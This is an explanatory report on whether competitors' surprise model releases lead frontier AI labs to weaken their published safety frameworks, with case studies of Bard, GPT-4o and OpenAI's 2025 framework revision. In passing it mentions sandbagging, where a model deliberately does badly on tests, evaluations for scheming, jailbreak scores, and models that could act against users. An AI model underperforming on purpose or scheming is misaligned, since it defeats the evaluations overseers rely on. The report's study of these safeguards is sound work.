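# Do rivals' surprise releases weaken frontier AI labs' published safety commitments?

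## What labs have promised and how weakening can be recognised

Frontier AI labs build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Each publishes a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or automated hacking, and what it will do if it finds them. The first frameworks were entirely voluntary. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

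The labs also compete with one another, and testing takes time. When a rival unexpectedly releases a strong model, a lab stands to lose more by spending another week on testing, so it has a reason to loosen its promises. Finding out whether labs do so requires knowing what they promised and what would count as loosening those promises.

### Three frameworks and a promise made in Seoul

Anthropic was the first, publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must put stronger safeguards in place, and groups those safeguards into standards. The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards, for example, cover the protection of a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and the filters and monitoring that hinder misuse by customers. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed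 eight versions of the policy. The largest change was a complete rewrite in February 2026, which ended the company's pause commitment, its promise to stop training or withhold a model if the required safeguards were not ready.

OpenAI (2023) published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and lists four versions up to April 2026. In the latest, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The lab also sets "alert thresholds", which a model should cross first, so that it doesn't reach a Critical Capability Level unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

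On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework, sixteen firms at a summit in Seoul promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks too. They were to do so before the next summit, in France, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Tech Monitor reported that they also promised to stop developing any product whose risks they could not mitigate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise and said that regulation would have to accompany it.

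Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had not delivered one. They scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%; Google DeepMind got 20%. The criteria were deliberately demanding, and the scores measure only what labs wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. Even so, the paper's main criticism is hard to dismiss. Much of the wording leaves so much to the lab's discretion that an outsider often cannot tell whether the lab has kept its word.

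### From a test result to a release decision

The rule on biology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates how much discretion labs have. The framework covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Before releasing a new frontier model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it and sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. The testers use a version that almost never refuses a request, because they want to know what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The biology tests follow the stages of making a weapon, from the idea through acquiring the materials to releasing the weapon.

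Staff then compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, based on the scores, how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has. If it is unsure, it can order a deeper study, such as laboratory work or an assessment by an external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests the lab's models.

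OpenAI uses two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give someone with only basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 could. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if it can engineer or synthesise a biological threat from start to finish without human help once connected to equipment.

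What follows from each level is quite different. At High, OpenAI may not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must meet a list of security requirements. The safeguards might include training the model to refuse, monitoring how people use it, and checking customers' identities. At Critical the duty begins before anyone outside has touched the model: OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. (Specified, which is less than built, though OpenAI separately promises that sufficient safeguards will protect such a model during development.)

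Staff describe the planned safeguards for a release in a second document, the Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group judges whether they are enough. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose changes. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the release decision and may accept any remaining risk or decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

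OpenAI has used both levels. It later said that its models had approached the High level in biology in June 2025, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity.

A deadline could affect nearly every step of this chain, because someone has to decide when the testing has gone on long enough, how to read a borderline score and whether the safeguards suffice. On safeguards, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the listed measures against misuse are promising but that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Under such a rule, a lab could go faster without changing the rule or openly breaking it.

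Some commitments also include a competitor clause, which makes a lab's obligations depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI's framework has one, and Google DeepMind has something similar. When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk from misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do. If they are about as capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning is sensible enough for a single launch, but Stelling and colleagues worry that over many such judgements, labs that measure themselves against one another could all lower their standards together.

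### Shocks and steady pressure

A release shock is a rival's model release whose timing or capability surprised the lab under study. The same release may surprise one lab but not another that had been tracking the rival's work. Evidence of surprise has to be independent of the change in commitments that the surprise is supposed to explain. It could come from what people at the lab said at the time, for example, or from forecasts that the release proved wrong. If the weakening itself counted as evidence of surprise, the argument would be circular.

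Steady competitive pressure is the continuing incentive to keep up with rivals, whether or not any one release is a surprise. It works partly by speeding up release schedules, which leaves less time for testing even in months without a surprise release. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI attributed its growing reliance on automated tests partly to releasing better models more often than ever. It credited technical advances for the faster pace and did not mention rivals, but a company whose competitors are also speeding up has an obvious reason to take advantage of such advances.

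### Five kinds of weakening

Weakening here means any of five changes. One concerns the evaluation window, which is the time testers have with a model, or a near-final version of it, before release. Another concerns the system card, also called a model card, which is the report a lab publishes with a model on its tests and safeguards. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of weakening | Invented example |
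|---|---|
| Shorter testing | A lab that used to give external evaluators four weeks with a model gives them five days. |
| A higher threshold | Safeguards used to start when a model could help a novice with one step of making a weapon; now they start when it can help with every step. |
| A softer obligation | "We will withhold the model" becomes "we will consider withholding the model". |
| A narrower reading of a rule | The lab must test every new model, so it calls the next one an update and skips the tests. |
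| Less disclosure | The system card comes out six weeks after the model and omits the hacking results. |

Readers can find a higher threshold or a softer obligation by comparing two versions of a framework. But a lab can also shorten its testing or interpret a commitment more narrowly without changing the text, so comparing documents alone would miss important changes.

"Weakening" here refers only to what a lab owes, whether or not the change was wise. For example, Anthropic had promised to repeat certain tests every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It said the delay had let its staff get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and in October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The new obligation is weaker on paper, but it may have produced better tests, and Anthropic mentioned no rival in explaining it. A May 2025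 revision, which Anthropic called minor, is harder to interpret charitably. Anthropic's security standard had excluded only one extreme kind of insider threat, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders"; the revised standard excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Changes that strengthen safety commitments also need counting, because recording only those that loosen them would exaggerate the weakening. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower tier of thresholds, Tracked Capability Levels, to catch risks that are significant but not critical. The same month Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, the authority to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

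### Five questions for every case

A lab may change its framework soon after a rival's launch for unrelated reasons. Five questions help to tell whether the launch contributed to the change.

1. Did the change follow the shock? If it came first, the shock did not cause it. The reverse inference is much weaker, because labs release models so often that almost any change comes shortly after somebody's launch.

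2. Had the lab planned it earlier? OpenAI committed itself to reviewing its framework at least once a year, so a revision that arrives on schedule needs no shock to explain it. An old plan can still change at the last minute, though, and then the interesting evidence is the difference between the plan and the result.

3. What reason did the lab give? Labs would rather credit learning than competition. An admission that rivals forced a change therefore carries more weight than a denial, and a claim to have learned something carries more weight when it is specific, as Anthropic's account of its late tests was.

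4. What do insiders or documents say? Emails, memos and the recollections of staff can show what people were worried about when they made the decision. Former employees may have quarrelled with the company, and anonymous ones are hard to check, so a document written at the time usually counts for more than a memory.

5. What else could explain it? A new law might, or an accident, or a change in the technology. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Three months later, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework too, citing a security incident that involved its own models and its test results for a coming one.

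### Four rival explanations

The simplest hypothesis is that rivals' surprise releases lead labs to weaken their safety commitments. A surprise release suddenly makes delay more damaging to a lab, and safety testing is vulnerable because much of it happens when the model is nearly finished and there is nothing else left to cut. If this is right, labs should change their commitments soon after surprise releases, the changes should be absent from earlier plans, and people inside the labs should link the changes to the releases. If a lab weakened its commitments when no rival had recently surprised it, that would count against the hypothesis.

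A second hypothesis is that steady pressure leads labs to weaken their commitments, and a rival's surprise release affects only when they do it. If so, labs that faced no surprise should weaken their commitments about as much over a year or two as labs that had just faced one. OpenAI's policy proposals are consistent with this view. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that keeping safety in step with capabilities will take collective action among labs and government measures that "shift incentives", which seems to describe a standing problem.

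The third explanation is that labs revise their rules because they learn. They wrote the rules for abilities no model yet had, and said from the start that they expected to revise them. Google DeepMind expects its framework to "evolve substantially", and OpenAI calls its own a living document. Learning should make some rules stricter and others looser, and there should be evidence of it, such as a test that failed to measure what it was supposed to or a threshold that turned out to be ambiguous. If nearly all the revisions went in the direction convenient for the labs, they would be hard to attribute to learning. Outsiders often cannot check. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without a log of changes and the reasons for them.

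Finally, shocks may sometimes make labs more careful. A rival's model with alarming abilities is a warning that a lab's own next model may have them too, and a rival that holds back its model makes it easier for others to do the same. Labs do borrow safety practices from each other. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its Capabilities and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had partly inspired its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Neither example involved a shock, but they show that rivals do not always push each other to hurry. If this hypothesis is right, labs should respond to a surprise with longer tests, stricter safeguards or a more limited release. It would be wrong if labs tightened only when their own test results or a regulator forced them to.

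More than one of these explanations can apply to the same lab at the same time. A lab might shorten its tests because of a rival's launch while raising a threshold because the old one made no sense. The first two explanations are the hardest to distinguish, since both predict weakening that could come right after a rival's release. Distinguishing them requires comparing the lab's actions with what it did when no rival had surprised it, and the public record of those periods is often thin.

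## The launches of Bard and GPT-4o, 2023 and 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by December Google's management had declared a "code red". Google launched its chatbot, Bard, on 21 March 2023. No lab had published a safety framework yet, so Google had no capability thresholds or pause commitment to weaken. It did have published principles and internal reviewers, two of whom tried to stop the launch.

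### Google's caution before ChatGPT

Google's public commitments at the time were its AI Principles. Search Engine Land lists seven, including that AI applications should avoid unfair bias and "be built and tested for safety". The principles are very general, and the first leaves nearly everything to Google's judgement. As Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) states it, the company weighs a broad range of social and economic factors and goes ahead where it believes the likely benefit justifies it.

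Google had been cautious about releasing chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, three people told the New York Times (republished by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Google's search business, later testified in an antitrust trial that releasing its chatbot technology had seemed "not quite yet responsible" because of factual errors and toxic output. Fortune (2023) reported that Google was using the delay in its defence, to argue that it had acted out of concern for society and not as a complacent monopolist.

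Google also had a commercial reason to wait. In December 2022 the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz pointed out that chatbots were badly suited to carrying advertisements, which had brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in 2021. So some of Google's caution was probably self-interest. ChatGPT threatened its search business, which quickly gave Google a commercial reason to release a chatbot instead.

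ChatGPT surprised Google because a small rival had released it and the public loved it. Its abilities can't have surprised Google much, because Google's researchers had developed the underlying technology and the company already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA. The best evidence of Google's surprise is how much it reorganised. According to a memo and a recording that Grant and Metz obtained, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, upended the work of numerous groups, and staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments moved to building and releasing AI products.

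### The review of Bard

The pressure soon affected how Google checked products for harm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times, reported in January that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms. Jen Gennai, who directed the Responsible Innovation group in charge of upholding Google's AI Principles, said in a recording that Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had met the executives on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and told them to fast-track AI projects. She added that some of the executives said they would maintain safety standards.

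Gennai gave that team a similar message in December. Google scored products on several measures before release. They still had to reach 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, where staff might otherwise have aimed for 99%. These figures come from a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. It also appeared in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if the company called it an "experiment".

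Google publicly described a higher standard. On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) that outside "trusted testers" would try Bard before the public did, and promised that its answers would meet "a high bar for quality, safety, and groundedness". BNN Bloomberg's *Google releases ChatGPT rival AI 'Bard' to early testers* (2023) quoted that phrase. That same month, an employee posted an internal message, viewed by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Another tester found that Bard's advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash.

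In March two members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed because Bard was an experiment, and claimed to have corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks. Gennai also told Bloomberg that the decision was up to a group of senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

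The two accounts conflict only in part. Gennai disputed having played down the risks, but she explained the removal of the recommendation rather than denying it. By her explanation, Google's reviewers lost their say over the launch because the company called Bard an experiment. That is the fourth kind of weakening, a narrower reading of a rule. The lower fairness score is close to a raised threshold, and the green lane was a proposal to shorten the review.

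A Google spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority, and the company credited the internal debates with making Bard's launch a limited one. At first, only people in the United States and the United Kingdom could sign up. Pichai told employees in a memo, which Newsio (2023) published, that 80,000 of them had helped test Bard. Google had broken no published rule. Two employees told Bloomberg that, with a few exceptions, ethics reviews of its products were almost entirely voluntary.

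### One week to test GPT-4o

By May 2024 OpenAI did have a safety framework, so outsiders could compare its conduct with a written rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to grading its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower in every area with its safeguards in place. This was stricter on paper than the 2025 version, which lets OpenAI release high-graded models with sufficient safeguards.

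OpenAI also promised to test continually, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. But it set no minimum time for the tests, and its leadership could already decide without the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did foresee commercial pressure and planned safety drills at least once a year, partly to practise withstanding "the pressures of our business or our culture".

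GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, was the first big occasion to use the framework. OpenAI presented it on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference, I/O. According to sources cited in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), OpenAI chose the date because it knew Google planned to announce new AI features and tease a model with similar abilities, and it wanted to draw attention away from them.

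The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Staff had received invitations to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the Post's three anonymous sources said. A source told Kahn and colleagues that the safety teams had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day and pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. Murati had sometimes delayed launches after such requests but said this date could not change.

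An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously to give the company's side, confirmed that testing took a single week and called that sufficient but "squeezed". This person had foreseen the problem in April and agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

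The fallback was a real safeguard because a bad result could have changed which model was released without delaying the launch. But it depended on the tests producing that result within the week and on someone having time to understand it. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that its time would be short. The OpenAI representative said a week was enough to complete the tests, but the sources of Kahn and colleagues said the testing was not entirely finished or verified at launch.

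Some of the testing was less rushed. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how more than 100 outside "red teamers", people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, worked on versions of it from early March to late June. They concentrated on its voice features, which OpenAI held back in May. The time pressure was on the tests for catastrophic risks in the text model, which OpenAI released that month. The independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research assessed GPT-4o for dangerous autonomy and scheming only after the text version was public. They found little to worry about, but their results came too late to have delayed the launch.

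This was the framework's first major use, so there is no earlier evaluation period to compare the week with. The evidence that testing was too short is that the testers asked for more time and OpenAI later said it should not work that way again.

### The dispute over persuasion

Kahn and colleagues also reported a more serious allegation. According to one source, an OpenAI researcher found some time after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's limit on persuasion, and told colleagues that the model might be a "high" risk. Under the framework, a model rated "medium" could write material about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece. One rated "high" would match what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election.

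OpenAI denied that GPT-4o had crossed the limit. It said that the higher ratings came from a methodological flaw in the later tests, that medium had been correct, and that hundreds of millions of people had since used the model safely. (The last point is weak evidence about persuasion, since people whom a model has persuaded may not notice.)

The system card came out on 8 August, almost three months after the launch, and its results make OpenAI's explanation plausible. In the text tests, people read articles by GPT-4o or talked to it about political topics, and OpenAI measured how far their opinions moved. The model's material was no more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons, which put it just inside the medium risk level. In the voice tests, its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65%.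 A model with these results would have to become far more persuasive to sway a country.

Still, OpenAI did not discuss the higher ratings in the card's section on persuasion, so outsiders can't examine the flaw. The launch had also changed the consequences of a high rating. In the framework's worked example of a newly trained model that scores high on persuasion, OpenAI would hold the model back until safeguards had brought the score down to medium, and outside auditors would check the result if OpenAI could find qualified ones. For a model already on the market, the same rule would have meant withdrawing it or quickly adding safeguards. That gave OpenAI a strong reason to look for faults in the test, whether or not there were any.

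OpenAI did not loosen the written limit in response. In its February 2025 update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) still stated that it could release only models rated medium or below.

### One surprise and one known date

The answers to the five questions differ between the two launches, starting with timing. Google's management changed its approach to risk within weeks of ChatGPT's release, whereas OpenAI compressed its testing before Google had announced anything. OpenAI was trying to launch before a scheduled Google event whose contents it roughly knew, so GPT-4o was not a response to a release shock as defined here.

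Google's earlier plans for Bard are hard to establish. Goldman quotes Pichai as saying in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line", and that it still had a lot of issues. The remark is better evidence that the product was not ready in late 2022 than that ChatGPT forced Google to launch early, because Pichai was explaining how OpenAI had got there first, and Bard appeared roughly when he described, a few months after ChatGPT. With GPT-4o, the haste was part of the plan, since the preparedness team knew weeks ahead that time would be tight. Knowing the date let the team rehearse and prepare a fallback, but did not give it more time with the finished model.

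Neither company publicly blamed a rival. OpenAI told Kahn and colleagues that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with a safety team arranging a fallback in April because the date would be tight. According to Gennai, Google said internally that releasing AI was "the company priority".

The evidence from insiders is stronger for Bard than for GPT-4o. Bloomberg spoke to 18 people and the New York Times to 15, though the Times's sources included Microsoft staff and some Google sources may have spoken to both. Reporters also saw messages and heard a recording from the time. GPT-4o's short testing is well established because OpenAI confirmed it. The claim that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google rests on anonymous sources, though the launch date makes it easy to believe.

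Other causes may also have contributed. Google's ethics work was in trouble well before ChatGPT. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg that the turning point was the removal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the ethical AI team, in late 2020 and early 2021. This makes it less likely that ChatGPT's release alone broke a healthy system, but the earlier trouble doesn't explain why the fairness standard slipped that December. ChatGPT's release does, and it is hard to see what else would. At OpenAI, inexperience may explain some of the chaos, since the team was running the process for the first time.

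Comparisons with launches that followed no surprise suggest that steady competitive pressure can itself weaken safety work. Microsoft had seen its partner OpenAI's newest model in the summer of 2022, yet it moved most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups that October, before ChatGPT came out. It laid off the rest in March 2023, the same month that Sam Schillace, one of its executives, wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things "that can be fixed later". Microsoft said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. At OpenAI, William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned three months before the GPT-4o launch, had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. When OpenAI launched its o1 model in September 2024, some staff again thought it was not safe enough to release, though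 two members of the board's safety committee called the evaluations rigorous. A source told Kahn and colleagues that Altman had pushed for speed largely to show investors in a coming funding round that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors.

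## DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's changes of spring 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Over the next three months OpenAI promised to bring releases forward, testers complained that they had only days to examine its models, and the company rewrote its safety framework, adding a clause about competitors. Some of this had started before R1's release, so R1 cannot have caused all of it.

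### Why R1 was a shock

R1 performed about as well as o1, one of OpenAI's best models. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 had cost far less to develop and needed far fewer Nvidia chips. Business Recorder's *OpenAI chief Altman says DeepSeek's R1 model 'impressive'* (2025) reports DeepSeek's own figures, which put the cost of using R1 at between a twentieth and a fiftieth of o1's, depending on the task, and the cost of the computing power to train an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, at less than $6 million.

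Investors had assumed better AI would need ever more computing power. DeepSeek's app became the most popular free app in Apple's store over the following weekend, and on Monday 27 January some technology and energy stocks tumbled, according to Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025).

Falling share prices show that R1 surprised investors. The best evidence of whether it surprised OpenAI is a post that Monday by its chief executive, Sam Altman, which The Hill quotes in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. Altman admired "what they're able to deliver for the price", promised that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models", and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". He ended the post with "we will pull up some releases."

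The word "new" suggests that Altman had not previously counted DeepSeek as a serious competitor. But R1 only matched a model that OpenAI was already selling, and DeepSeek had published its figures for V3 in December, so a lab that followed DeepSeek's work had some warning. R1 was a release shock mainly because of its price and how quickly DeepSeek had caught up.

Altman's promise is unusually direct evidence because OpenAI's chief executive was publicly changing release dates in response to a rival. A few months earlier, the company had told Kahn and colleagues that its own safety and readiness processes alone determined those dates. But Altman didn't say which releases would come sooner, or whether their testing would be shorter.

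### From R1 to o3

| Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | 0 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 27 January | 7 | Altman promises to bring some releases forward |
| 7 February | 18 | OpenAI tells the Paris AI summit that it is revising its safety framework |
| February | under 40 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 as a research preview |
| 11 April | 81 | The Financial Times reports that testers get only days |
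| 14 April | 84 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.1 without a system card |
| 15 April | 85 | OpenAI publishes the revised framework |
| 16 April | 86 | OpenAI releases o3 |

OpenAI was already preparing some of these models when R1 appeared. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, OpenAI's paper for the Paris summit, mentions that the company invited safety researchers in December 2024 to apply for early access to its next frontier models. R1 may have changed when OpenAI released those models, but it can't be why OpenAI was building them.

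The summit paper also contains a small example of late disclosure. OpenAI had just launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and promised a system card "before we expand access", so some customers were using the tool before the card existed. OpenAI had already published GPT-4o's system card late.

### Days of testing instead of months

The Financial Times published "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time" on 11 April. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and the groups that assess its models just days for their evaluations, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had six months. One current tester called the change "reckless" and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", as quoted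 in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

Two of the complaints concerned which models OpenAI tested. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes both.

One was about fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on chosen material. Someone who wanted a biological weapon might fine-tune a model on virology papers, so testers can do something similar to find out how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

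The other complaint was about checkpoints, the intermediate versions of a model that a lab saves during development. OpenAI ran some safety tests on checkpoints and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the later version might have abilities that nobody had tested.

OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly. That answer is weak because OpenAI had set its own standard, even though the industry had none. In its 2023 framework, which still applied that week, it had promised to run its evaluations on versions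 "fine-tuned" for the particular kind of misuse in question.

The reply about automation is better, and comparing six months with a few days does exaggerate the change. OpenAI finished GPT-4 before it had a safety framework, so its testers presumably had to work out much of what to look for. By 2025 it had a growing set of automated tests it could rerun on each new model. It was also releasing models more often, and testers who have just examined one model need less time for a slightly better one. They could learn as much from a few days with a small update as from a few weeks with an entirely new model.

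However, o3 was a substantial update. In the framework it published the day before the launch, OpenAI used the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational model improvement" and wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. As models approach a threshold, borderline results that automated tests can't settle become more likely, and following them up takes people and time.

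The comparison with GPT-4 is also weak evidence that R1 was the cause, because OpenAI had already compressed its tests of GPT-4o into about a week in May 2024, eight months before R1. Most of the fall from six months to a few days had happened before R1's release. Accounts of the report also differ on which rivals mattered. The Decoder and City AM both name Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with, while Investing.com mentions DeepSeek, but as general background. This evidence fits steady competitive pressure better than a single shock, although R1 may have shortened testing periods that were already short.

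### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

Three days after the report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, told TechCrunch that the company didn't plan to publish one because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model", according to the excerpt on AllSides (2025).

This argument has some merit. OpenAI initially offered GPT-4.1 only to software developers, and it was not a reasoning model like o1. If a model is clearly less dangerous than one the lab has already tested, a full set of new tests may add little. But Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted that the model scored higher on coding benchmarks than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only weeks before and for which it had published safety findings. OpenAI had also published safety findings for o3-mini, which was not its largest model.

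OpenAI broke no clear promise. It had said that it "regularly" published system cards for new frontier systems, and a lab that defines "frontier" itself can always keep such a promise. The revised framework, published a day later, applies to "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to release and to updates whose abilities have grown unexpectedly, but OpenAI still doesn't define "frontier" and leaves unclear cases to its own Safety Advisory Group. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models.

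Some results appeared later, when OpenAI brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.96 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) written by people, but only 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. These scores measure how well the model refuses, but not how much harm it could do if it complied.

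The GPT-4.1 launch therefore involved less disclosure and a narrow reading of a rule. No available evidence links either to R1.

### What OpenAI changed in its framework

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April. Some of the main differences from the 2023 version are these:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Looser |
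| Risk levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High and Critical only | Less detail |
| Fine-tuned versions | Tests include versions fine-tuned for misuse | Fine-tuning depends on the access attackers would have, for example if OpenAI releases the weights | Looser |
| Timing of tests | Continual, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before release, and earlier if forecasts justify it | Looser |
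| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test a model if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and feasible | Looser |
| Critical level for AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to double efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Looser |
| Critical level for hacking | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects" | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stricter |
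| Models that could act against their users or OpenAI | Evidence of good behaviour required at Critical | Safeguards also required before large-scale internal use of a model rated High for hacking | Stricter |

The stricter rules cover a model that can break into many well-protected systems but not into every piece of software, which the 2023 wording on finding flaws would have missed. In September 2026 OpenAI gave its Astra model a Critical rating because it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems". OpenAI also began to require a Safeguards Report and a detailed list of security measures, and started studying new dangers such as sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

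Still, OpenAI loosened more rules than it tightened, and it was more open about some of the loosened rules than others. Its log of twelve key changes includes persuasion and the discarded risk levels, but omits that OpenAI dropped its general promise to test fine-tuned versions and its rule about testing after each doubling of computing power.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that the company had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. CyberScoop reported that he thought people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were needed, and that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it. But he objected that OpenAI should have been clearer about the removal. OpenAI can argue that outsiders can't freely fine-tune a model whose weights they don't have, and that its testers still use a version that hardly ever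 refuses. But if the Financial Times was right, OpenAI had already stopped running the tests on new models when it removed the promise.

#### Persuasion

OpenAI argued for removing persuasion on the grounds that many of these risks need solutions from society as a whole, and that they don't meet its new criteria for a tracked risk. Such a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Instead of tracking persuasion, OpenAI would restrict the use of its models in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate influence operations after release.

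Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were getting more persuasive. But a safety researcher at another organisation, speaking anonymously, thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with the problem, because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than, say, help with a biological weapon.

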